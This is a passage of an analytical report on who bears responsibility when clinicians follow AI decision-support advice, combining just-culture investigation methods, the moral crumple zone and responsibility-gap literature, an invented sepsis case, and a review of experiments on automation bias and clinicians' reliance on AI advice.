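Patient-safety investigators have long had to decide how much of an accident to attribute to the last person involved. The psychologist James Reason, who shaped much of their thinking, contrasts two approaches in *Human error* (2000): a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, and a system approach, which examines the conditions people work under and builds defences against their errors.

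Reason pictured those defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, describes two kinds of hole. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses in the system's design or management, such as understaffing. Most incidents involve both.

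If the antibiotic in the original sepsis case was a mistake, the doctor's click was the active failure. The latent conditions included her having to cover four wards, the pre-ticked orders and an unannounced change of threshold. They were there before her shift began, and they would affect the next doctor too. Hospitals can find latent conditions before anyone is hurt if staff report near misses. This works less well for decision-support software, because staff can report a near miss only if they notice that the advice was wrong.

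The Swiss cheese model explains how an accident happened but does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. To judge that, investigators in the English health service use a substitution test, in which they ask whether other staff with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. Under NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025), a yes means the organisation keeps looking for causes in the system. The organisation may use the tool only once an inquiry starts to raise concerns about an individual, and patient-safety staff must complete it with the workforce team. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Promote a just culture* suggests the same question to employers and treats a yes as a sign of wider problems.

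A hospital could come close to running the test by showing ten comparable doctors the same record and alert, with the same few minutes to respond and no hint of what happened next. If eight of them accept the orders, retraining the original doctor will do little to protect future patients.

The test is weak when everyone on a ward has fallen into the habit of accepting AI alerts unread. Each person passes, because the others would have done the same. That result correctly shows that the problem is bigger than one person, but investigators should not conclude that the habit is acceptable. They still have to find out who allowed it to form.

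### Why blame lands on the clinician

Outside formal investigations, people often do the opposite and blame whoever was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how they hold an operator responsible for an accident even though the operator had limited control over the automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

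One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

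The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a closer parallel to clinical software. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that American regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When an autopilot hands over within those rules, by definition it has not failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

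The label "decision support" can have the same effect. If a product only advises, every bad decision belongs to the clinician who took the advice. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that some of these products are really "decision substitution". If an algorithm is so complex that nobody could assess the grounds for its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the clinician cannot adopt that recommendation as her own judgement. In practice the software decides, even if the vendor insists that a clinician must review each recommendation.

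Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error implying that it hadn't, so the technician delivered more. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame when the operators at Three Mile Island did not. The technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The overdoses also became public almost two years after the first one, after inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer.

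Elish draws on a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage. Her cases show that the pattern occurs and suggest when to expect it, but they don't show how common it is. They also concern public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about legal liability. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from everyone else involved with an AI system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Suppose software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for people of some ethnic backgrounds, and its recommendation makes her more likely to doubt her own assessment. Yet English guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally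 accountable for it. An injured patient also has an easier case against the doctor and her employer than against the developer. Lawton, who runs clinical AI for a hospital trust in Bradford, declares potential personal liability as a competing interest.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making: Rethinking personal moral responsibility* argues that a lawsuit damages a clinician personally and professionally, even though the employer usually pays. A developer that faces no liability for wrong outputs also has little incentive to make its system better than profit requires. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians who feel responsible for an incident can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress. They normally recover in part by learning from what went wrong, which is hard when nobody can explain the error.

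Lawton and colleagues propose changing what the software displays. It could predict blood results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could then choose a treatment. They think clinicians would accept liability more readily for decisions they understood and had made themselves. They are warning about where the law could lead, and do not report how many clinicians have ended up in this position.

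### When nobody deserves the blame

In a moral crumple zone, people blame the wrong person, whereas in a responsibility gap, someone is wronged and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the sepsis alert.

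| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame for the harm | Developer, committee and doctor each have a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those who ask | The doctor cannot tell the patient why the software flagged her |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to citizens | A public hospital cannot explain the score because a private supplier keeps the method secret |
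| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The committee regards the threshold as a technical setting |

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A fund that compensates injured patients would reduce the effects of a culpability gap, but it would not help a doctor explain her decisions to a patient. Software that shows how it calculates its scores would help her do that, but it might not make the committee take its job seriously.

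Philosophers disagree about how much a culpability gap matters. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea in 2004, thought that society had to choose between giving up machines that learn and giving up human responsibility for what they do. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and people accept this if engineers have taken all reasonable precautions. But people are still arguing about what reasonable care means for AI, while engineers already know what it means for a bridge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, and point out that large organisations produced them long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to each outcome.

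Responsibility gaps also do practical damage. People who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. A gap can also strengthen the desire for a scapegoat, in which case it creates a moral crumple zone. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility as the solution.

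### Four questions to ask about an incident

These ideas can be combined into four questions. The combination is original to this report, and nobody has tested it on real incidents.

1. **Did the clinician use the tool as instructed?** Only instructions that she had received and could follow should count. Otherwise a developer could turn every bad outcome into misuse by adding "verify each recommendation independently" to the manual.
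2. **Could she have detected the error?** The substitution test helps here. The comparison is with a competent peer who had the same screen and the same patient, and did not know how the story ended.
3. **Did she have the time and authority to refuse?** A right to refuse means little if using it takes twenty minutes that she does not have, or damages her career. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) similarly holds that blame is unfair if a person could not practically have acted otherwise or did not adequately understand the situation.
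4. **Who set those conditions?** The answer may be a developer, a committee or a manager. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, for instance, count the managers who decide whether and how doctors must use AI among those who share control over it.

A clinician misuses a tool if she knowingly or carelessly departs from instructions she could have followed, or if she accepts an error she could have detected and was free to reject. In other cases, the failure has a different cause. The fourth question is worth asking even when she is at fault, because the same conditions may lead a more careful colleague to make a mistake.

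### The sepsis case in four versions

In each of the following variants of the invented sepsis case, the patient turns out not to have sepsis, and the unnecessary antibiotics give her a serious bowel infection.

| Version | Used as instructed? | Error detectable? | Time and authority to refuse? | Who set the conditions? | Misuse by the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label use | No | Yes | Yes | The doctor, mainly | Yes |
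| Careless acceptance | On paper, yes | Yes | Yes | The doctor, and whoever designed the order form | Yes |
| Undetectable error | Yes | No | Yes, but no reason to | The developer, and the hospital that installed the update | No |
| Penalty for refusal | Yes | Yes, and she detects it | No | The hospital | No |

The manual excludes patients in the first two days after major surgery, and the hospital has switched off alerts for them. The doctor learned this in training, but she types the patient's readings into the software's calculator anyway, gets 0.63 and orders antibiotics because of it. This off-label use is misuse in the regulators' sense, and since nobody pushed her into it, the responsibility is mostly hers. If the hospital had instead ignored the manual and switched on alerts for every ward without telling her, the tool would still be operating outside its purpose, but the hospital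 would be misusing it.

Doctors can sometimes justify departing from a manual. For example, they often prescribe drugs for purposes the manufacturer never listed, and they can support this with evidence and a plan for monitoring the patient. A comparable justification would be a defence for using the score after surgery, but this doctor never considered whether the score would work there.

**Careless acceptance.** On a quiet night, the doctor is covering only one ward. The nurse has typed the pulse as 180 instead of 80, and the alert shows 180 beside earlier readings near 80. The doctor accepts the orders without checking the readings. A competent peer with as much time would have noticed the error, so she fails the substitution test. She has misused the tool both in the human-factors sense and by the ordinary standard of what she should have known. The pre-ticked order form made the mistake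 easier and deserves attention, but it does not explain why she ignored the readings in front of her.

**An undetectable error.** An update has made the software read one blood result in the wrong units. The screen still shows the right number, so the doctor cannot see the error. She examines the patient, finds ambiguous signs and reasonably gives some weight to the score. She has not misused the software, and her position is close to that of the Therac-25 technicians. If ordinary testing would have revealed the fault, the developer is to blame, and perhaps also the hospital if it installed the update without checking it. If both took every reasonable precaution, there may be a culpability gap, though the hospital would still owe the patient an explanation.

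The doctor examines the patient and concludes, correctly, that pain explains the fast pulse. But the hospital lets only a consultant cancel a sepsis alert, and it marks doctors down at their annual appraisal if treatment starts late. The consultant does not answer the phone, so the doctor accepts the orders. She thinks the software is wrong, so she is not over-relying on it. Agency has shifted to the people who wrote these rules, and Parasuraman and Riley would call their conduct abuse.

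### Whether this excuses negligence

Latent conditions such as time pressure and badly designed forms can be found in almost any hospital, and they don't necessarily excuse a careless doctor. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds designers responsible for how an AI system performs, and usually holds the physician and the hospital jointly responsible for its use. But it holds the treating physician alone responsible for acting on the system's output, possibly even when the system behaves in a way that nobody anticipated.

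That position is more defensible if "responsible" means answerable. A doctor who gave a patient unnecessary antibiotics should explain what she did and help put it right, whatever the software told her, but she does not necessarily deserve blame. Under Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between accountability and culpability, an investigator can require her to explain without assuming she was at fault. In the version with the wrong units, the doctor would owe the patient a full account even though she had done nothing wrong.

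A system approach does not rule out action against individuals either. The NHS guide that preceded the *Being fair tool* (the Essex trust EPUT has released a copy) advised against singling out a person who passed the substitution test, but added that the response might still include that person. Under the four questions, the doctor is at fault in two of the four versions. Investigators using them would excuse a negligent doctor only if they accepted "the system" as an answer to the fourth question without naming anyone. The person who set the threshold or wrote the rule also has duties and can neglect them.

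The objection is harder to answer when a doctor has time to check some alerts but not all. Suppose she receives 30 alerts in a ten-hour night and needs 12 minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take six hours and leave too little time for her other patients. An investigator can easily show that she had time to check the one alert that went wrong, but she did not know beforehand which one that would be. She did about as well as anyone could if she examined the patients whose scores surprised her and accepted the rest, but she was careless if she checked none, however busy she was. Hospital records may not show which she did.

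The threat of dismissal restricts a doctor's freedom far more than the threat of an awkward conversation at her appraisal. The danger to the patient also matters. If the patient had a life-threatening allergy to the ordered antibiotic, the threat of a bad appraisal would not excuse giving it. There is no formula for how much a doctor should risk for a patient who faces moderate harm.

Lost skill raises a different difficulty, because a doctor who has used a tool for years may miss an error that she would once have caught. She passes the substitution test when compared with colleagues who have used the same tool, since they would miss the error too, but she might fail it when compared with doctors who have never had the tool. The tracing condition allows responsibility to rest on an earlier choice, as it does for the drunk driver. But this doctor may never have chosen to use the software,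 and she may not have noticed her skill fading. The hospital chose the tool and could have tested her without it. Whether the hospital is responsible depends on whether its managers had good reason to expect the decline.

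## Experiments on how far clinicians follow AI advice

After an incident, an investigator usually has to guess whether a competent colleague would have caught the tool's error. Researchers can measure this in advance by showing many doctors the same case with advice they know to be wrong. In the standard experiment, each doctor works through several written cases or scans, some with correct advice and some with incorrect advice. Ideally, the researchers randomly choose which cases get incorrect advice, so that case difficulty cannot explain a difference in performance. If the doctors do much worse on the cases with incorrect advice, the advice has influenced their decisions.

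### Correct and incorrect advice

An early experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), tested whether doctors treat advice from AI differently from a colleague's. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both kinds of doctor were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they relied on it just as much. Doctors' stated opinions of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how much they depend on it.

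Individual doctors differed widely in how well they resisted wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists correctly diagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and about 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Gaube and colleagues found that no participant characteristic they measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

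Later evidence supports the result about labels. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, a news report from October 2026, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they thought a specialist or an AI had written it. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to accept advice.

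Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

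| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked a normal vessel as a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

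Readers can also miss cancers when the software fails to mark them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set, but the comparison with the same readers' unaided work makes the result more informative than a count of mistakes.

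The experiments by Gaube and Dratsch had no comparison without AI advice, so doctors may have made some of the counted mistakes anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions for every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, and the remaining difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

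The assistant also helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison favored the assistant, however, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Studies can also isolate the effect of advice by recording a doctor's own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then estimated again with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of those assessments and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure left the rate of these harmful reversals at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. This rate is not comparable with Dratsch's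 figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

The advice in all these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would expect from a good image-reading tool. A quarter of the advice was wrong in Gaube's experiment, and 30% in Dratsch's. Researchers need that many errors to measure a doctor's response in a short session, but the results therefore cannot show how often patients come to harm. The artificial setting could also bias the response in either direction. Participants may check less carefully than they would for a real patient, because their mistakes harm nobody. They may also check more carefully, because they have no other patients waiting and because seeing several errors in an hour may make them more suspicious than a doctor whose tool has worked well for months.

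### Doctors with training in AI

Training doctors in how language models fail should help them spot those failures. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

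In one trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could all consult ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but did not have to use the AI. The 22 physicians in the control group had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration entry, the errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognisable to a trained doctor. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

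| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences are larger than the raw differences because the researchers calculated them with a statistical model. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger still. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors could not have misled everyone in the group offered the flawed advice.

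Physicians in the trial were still misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The model's age matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors could find the remaining ones just as hard to recognise. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested supplementing training with prompts to scrutinise the AI's advice more closely.

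### How often the advice must be right

Doctors who sometimes follow wrong advice can still do better with a tool than without it. Whether they do depends on how often it is right. Let R be the doctors' accuracy when the advice is right, W their accuracy when it is wrong, and q the share of advice that is right. Their overall accuracy is then:

qR + (1 − q)W

If B is their accuracy with no advice at all, the tool helps only when the overall accuracy is greater than B. Provided that R is greater than W, this means that:

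q > (B − W) / (R − W)

The numerator is the accuracy that doctors lose when the advice is wrong. The denominator is the full difference between right and wrong advice.

In Qazi's trial, R was 90.5%, the share of cases in which the control group named the correct leading diagnosis. W has to be inferred. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the control group on their three error-free cases, their overall 76.1% is the average of 90.5% and W, so W is about 61.7%. The trial had no unaided group, so B has to be assumed. If B was 80%, the threshold is (80 − 61.7) / (90.5 − 61.7), or about 64%. Advice that was right less often than that would make these physicians less accurate than they would be without it.

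The threshold is very sensitive to the assumed value of B.

| Assumed unaided accuracy | Share of advice that must be right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 29% |
| 75% | 46% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 81% |

A tool could therefore help a hospital's weaker doctors and harm its stronger ones, even if they all responded to its advice in the same way. The threshold also depends on how W is estimated. Using the adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead of the raw one lowers W to about 54%, which raises the threshold for doctors with 80% unaided accuracy from 64% to 71%.

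In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with 73.0% accuracy without AI, McKnight's Senior Living reported. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times as much. Explanations of the biased model's predictions did little to reduce the harm.

The formula treats all cases as equally difficult. If a tool mostly fails on cases doctors also find hard, its errors do less harm than the formula implies, because doctors would often have been wrong anyway. Errors on cases doctors find easy do more harm than it implies. The formula also holds R and W constant while q changes, but a doctor who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them, and W would then fall as the tool improved. Finally, the formula counts every mistake equally, although a missed heart attack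 is much worse than an unnecessary blood test.

With the values from Qazi's trial, a tool that was right 90% of the time would raise the doctors' accuracy from the assumed 80% to about 88%. A doctor who simply copied the tool would do better, at 90%, because the others would lose more by failing to use good advice than they would gain by rejecting bad advice.

### Good advice that doctors do not use

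Doctors can have access to an accurate model and still gain almost nothing from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use ordinary references such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final answer and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

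The difference between the two groups of physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points against the model to 8 points in its favour, so the trial may have missed a modest benefit. The model may have scored much higher when it worked alone because physicians under-relied on it, rejecting good suggestions that conflicted with a first impression. Some physicians may also never have received the good suggestions, because they wrote their own prompts, whereas Goh and colleagues had carefully refined the prompt they used for the model alone. They did not measure how much each explanation contributed.

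Later trials have been more favourable to collaboration. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial, also led by Goh, on managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform the model alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested 70 clinicians using the cases and scoring from Goh's first trial. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians who had only conventional resources. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

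GPT-4 alone had done about as well in the earlier trial, so Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new way of working with it. That is plausible, though these were different clinicians who had had about two more years to get used to chatbots. There was also some harm that the averages don't show. Among clinicians who answered before they saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

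Doctors with a model did not clearly beat the model alone in any of these three trials. They would have if they had overridden the model only when it was likely to be wrong. This is evidence that human review does not automatically add accuracy, but written cases also remove the doctor's main advantage, because everything relevant is already in text that the model can read as well as the doctor can. The doctor in the sepsis example could go to the bedside and discover that the patient was in pain.

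Doctors may also discount AI because it is unfamiliar. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians read about patients with a possible urinary infection and estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a test result. A randomly chosen group saw results from a urine dipstick, which Danish doctors use routinely, and the rest saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's history. The researchers told the physicians that either test would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of uninfected patients.

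Since the two tests were equally accurate, they should have changed the physicians' estimates equally. The dipstick changed the estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI result changed them by 41% less. Of the physicians who saw AI results, 34.1% largely ignored them, compared with 6.7% of those who saw dipstick results. Physicians who used the AI tended to work in clinics that used more technology in general, but their prescribing habits were much like those of the physicians who ignored it.

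The physicians responded about correctly to a positive AI result but gave a negative one too little weight. With these accuracy figures, a positive result should double the odds of infection and a negative result should cut them to a third. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises it to 67%, while a negative one lowers it to 25%. When physicians used the dipstick, they took account of the fact that a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Their scepticism about negative AI results led them to prescribe antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

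Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich then showed physicians both results together and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. These physicians still changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent. The doctor in the sepsis example could easily make the same mistake. Her software uses the patient's pulse to calculate the score, so if she sees a high score and then notices the fast pulse, she may count the pulse twice.

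The Danish result may not conflict with Gaube's finding that the AI label made no difference to accuracy, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gaube's participants received a suggested diagnosis from either an AI or a colleague and could check it against the X-ray. The Danish physicians received only a positive or negative result, from either an unknown tool or a test they had used for years, and many reported that they did not understand how the tool reached its result. Familiarity may matter more than whether the adviser is human. If so, the scepticism could fade once a tool has been in a clinic for a while.

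### Whether doctors learn from results

The Danish physicians knew how accurate their tool was. A doctor who lacks that information might still learn this by noticing that patients do not respond as the tool predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this possibility in two experiments with doctors recruited online.

Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rate. After the last patient, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

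The drug worked in the first experiment, which included 105 doctors after exclusions. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with it and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both groups was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Working drug: high sensitivity | Working drug: low sensitivity | Useless drug: high sensitivity | Useless drug: low sensitivity |
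|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels in both experiments. When the drug worked, this would have harmed the patients labelled "low sensitivity". On average, each doctor withheld the drug from about 13 of those 30 patients, and between six and seven fewer of them would have recovered as a result. Among the 30 patients with the other label, fewer than two recoveries would have been lost.

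The doctors did not discover the error partly because the labels affected what they saw. In the second experiment, a typical doctor gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. That looks like success unless she also notices that about five of the seven untreated patients recovered. Doctors who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective. Vinas and colleagues think that several biases contributed, including automation bias and the doctors' tendency to use the drug mainly where they expected it to work.

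The experiments do not show that AI was responsible, because Vinas and colleagues included no group whose labels came from another source and no group without labels. In an earlier study, they found the same pattern among members of the public with a classification they did not present as AI. A false label from a laboratory or a senior colleague might mislead doctors just as much. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability also did not predict how they used the drug.

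The task was artificial in other ways. The doctors had no medical history or examination findings to consult, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so it was reasonable for them to trust it at first. But they received much clearer feedback than a hospital can provide, because real outcomes may arrive weeks later, often to a different doctor, and depend on many other factors. Most clinicians probably cannot do what a hospital expects if it relies on them individually to notice when a tool is failing. An analyst with the outcomes of all 60 patients in the experiment could have found the error in minutes.

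### When following advice is a loss of agency

A doctor who follows wrong advice may still have exercised agency if she first weighed it against her own examination. An experiment that counts only correct answers cannot distinguish her from a colleague who accepted the same advice without reading the case. Researchers could tell the two apart with the test for tracking, in which they change a fact that should make a doctor doubt the advice and see whether she then rejects it.

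Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring agency in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* because they recorded what physicians thought before showing them any advice. They asked 420 American primary care physicians about an invented patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for a referral. They then saw a randomly chosen AI recommendation for or against that step and made a final decision. The table gives the share who changed their minds.

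| Physician's first judgement | AI recommended treatment or referral | AI recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| In favour | 4.6% | 21.6% |

Advice to act was much more persuasive than advice to hold back. Two-thirds of the physicians who were initially against treatment or referral changed their decision when the AI recommended it, whereas only about a fifth of those in favour changed theirs when the AI recommended against it. The AI did not cause all of these changes, since 18% of the physicians who were initially against treatment changed their minds even though the AI agreed with them. The estimates are also imprecise. For physicians initially against treatment, the odds of changing their decision were about nine times as high when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 29.

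The cases had no correct answer, so the physicians who changed their minds may have made better or worse decisions. Referring a patient for an assessment carries little risk, and a generalist might reasonably do so when a specialised tool suggests it. Ryan and colleagues also suggest that physicians may have feared liability if they rejected an explicit AI recommendation. In that case, the recommendation would have changed the decision without changing the physician's opinion of the patient.

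The physicians' own accounts did not match their behaviour. Among those who initially opposed treatment and then saw the AI recommend it, only about 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the rest were either unaware of its influence or unwilling to admit it. Some may have believed, perhaps correctly, that they would have reconsidered anyway. A hospital could therefore get a much lower estimate of a tool's influence by surveying its doctors than by recording their decisions before and after they see the advice.

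## Whether explanations and disclosures let clinicians check the AI

Developers often add an explanation to an AI's output, such as a coloured patch on a scan or a paragraph of reasoning, to help doctors recognise and reject bad advice. "Transparency" covers several kinds of information, and most explanations supply only one of them, so whether an explanation helps depends on what the doctor was missing.

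### What a tool can hide

| Hidden information | Who needs it most | What a doctor can do with it at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| How the software computed the output | The developer, the hospital's technical staff, and investigators after an incident | Little, unless she notices that the software lacks an important input |
| Why the output holds for this patient | The clinician and the patient | Compare the reasons with what she sees, and correct a wrong entry |
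| How reliable the tool is for similar patients | The hospital before it buys the tool, and the clinician | Decide how much weight to give the output |
| Whether AI contributed at all | The patient, the next clinician, and investigators | Avoid mistaking the software's suspicion for a colleague's |

Someone can have one kind of information about an AI system without having the others. An engineer may be able to inspect every number inside a neural network and still not know why it flagged a particular patient. A hospital can measure how often alerts are correct without knowing anything about how the system calculates them.

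Reliability is probably the easiest of the four for a busy doctor to act on. In the invented sepsis case, 45 of 450 alerts were correct after the committee lowered the threshold. Suppose 100 of those alerts were for patients who had just had surgery, and only 4 of the 100 were correct. Of the other 350 alerts, 41 were correct, or about 12%. If the alert window showed the 4-in-100 figure for a patient just out of surgery, the doctor would have a good reason to examine the patient before ordering antibiotics, even without knowing how the score works.

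Clinicians who take over a patient's care often need to know whether AI contributed to an earlier judgement. Suppose a night doctor suspects sepsis because of a software score, but the note doesn't mention the software. If the software alerts again the next morning, the morning team may think it has confirmed the doctor's independent judgement, when the doctor's suspicion came from the same score.

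### How explanations work

An explanation is faithful if it truthfully reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it. All three main kinds of explanation risk being plausible without being faithful.

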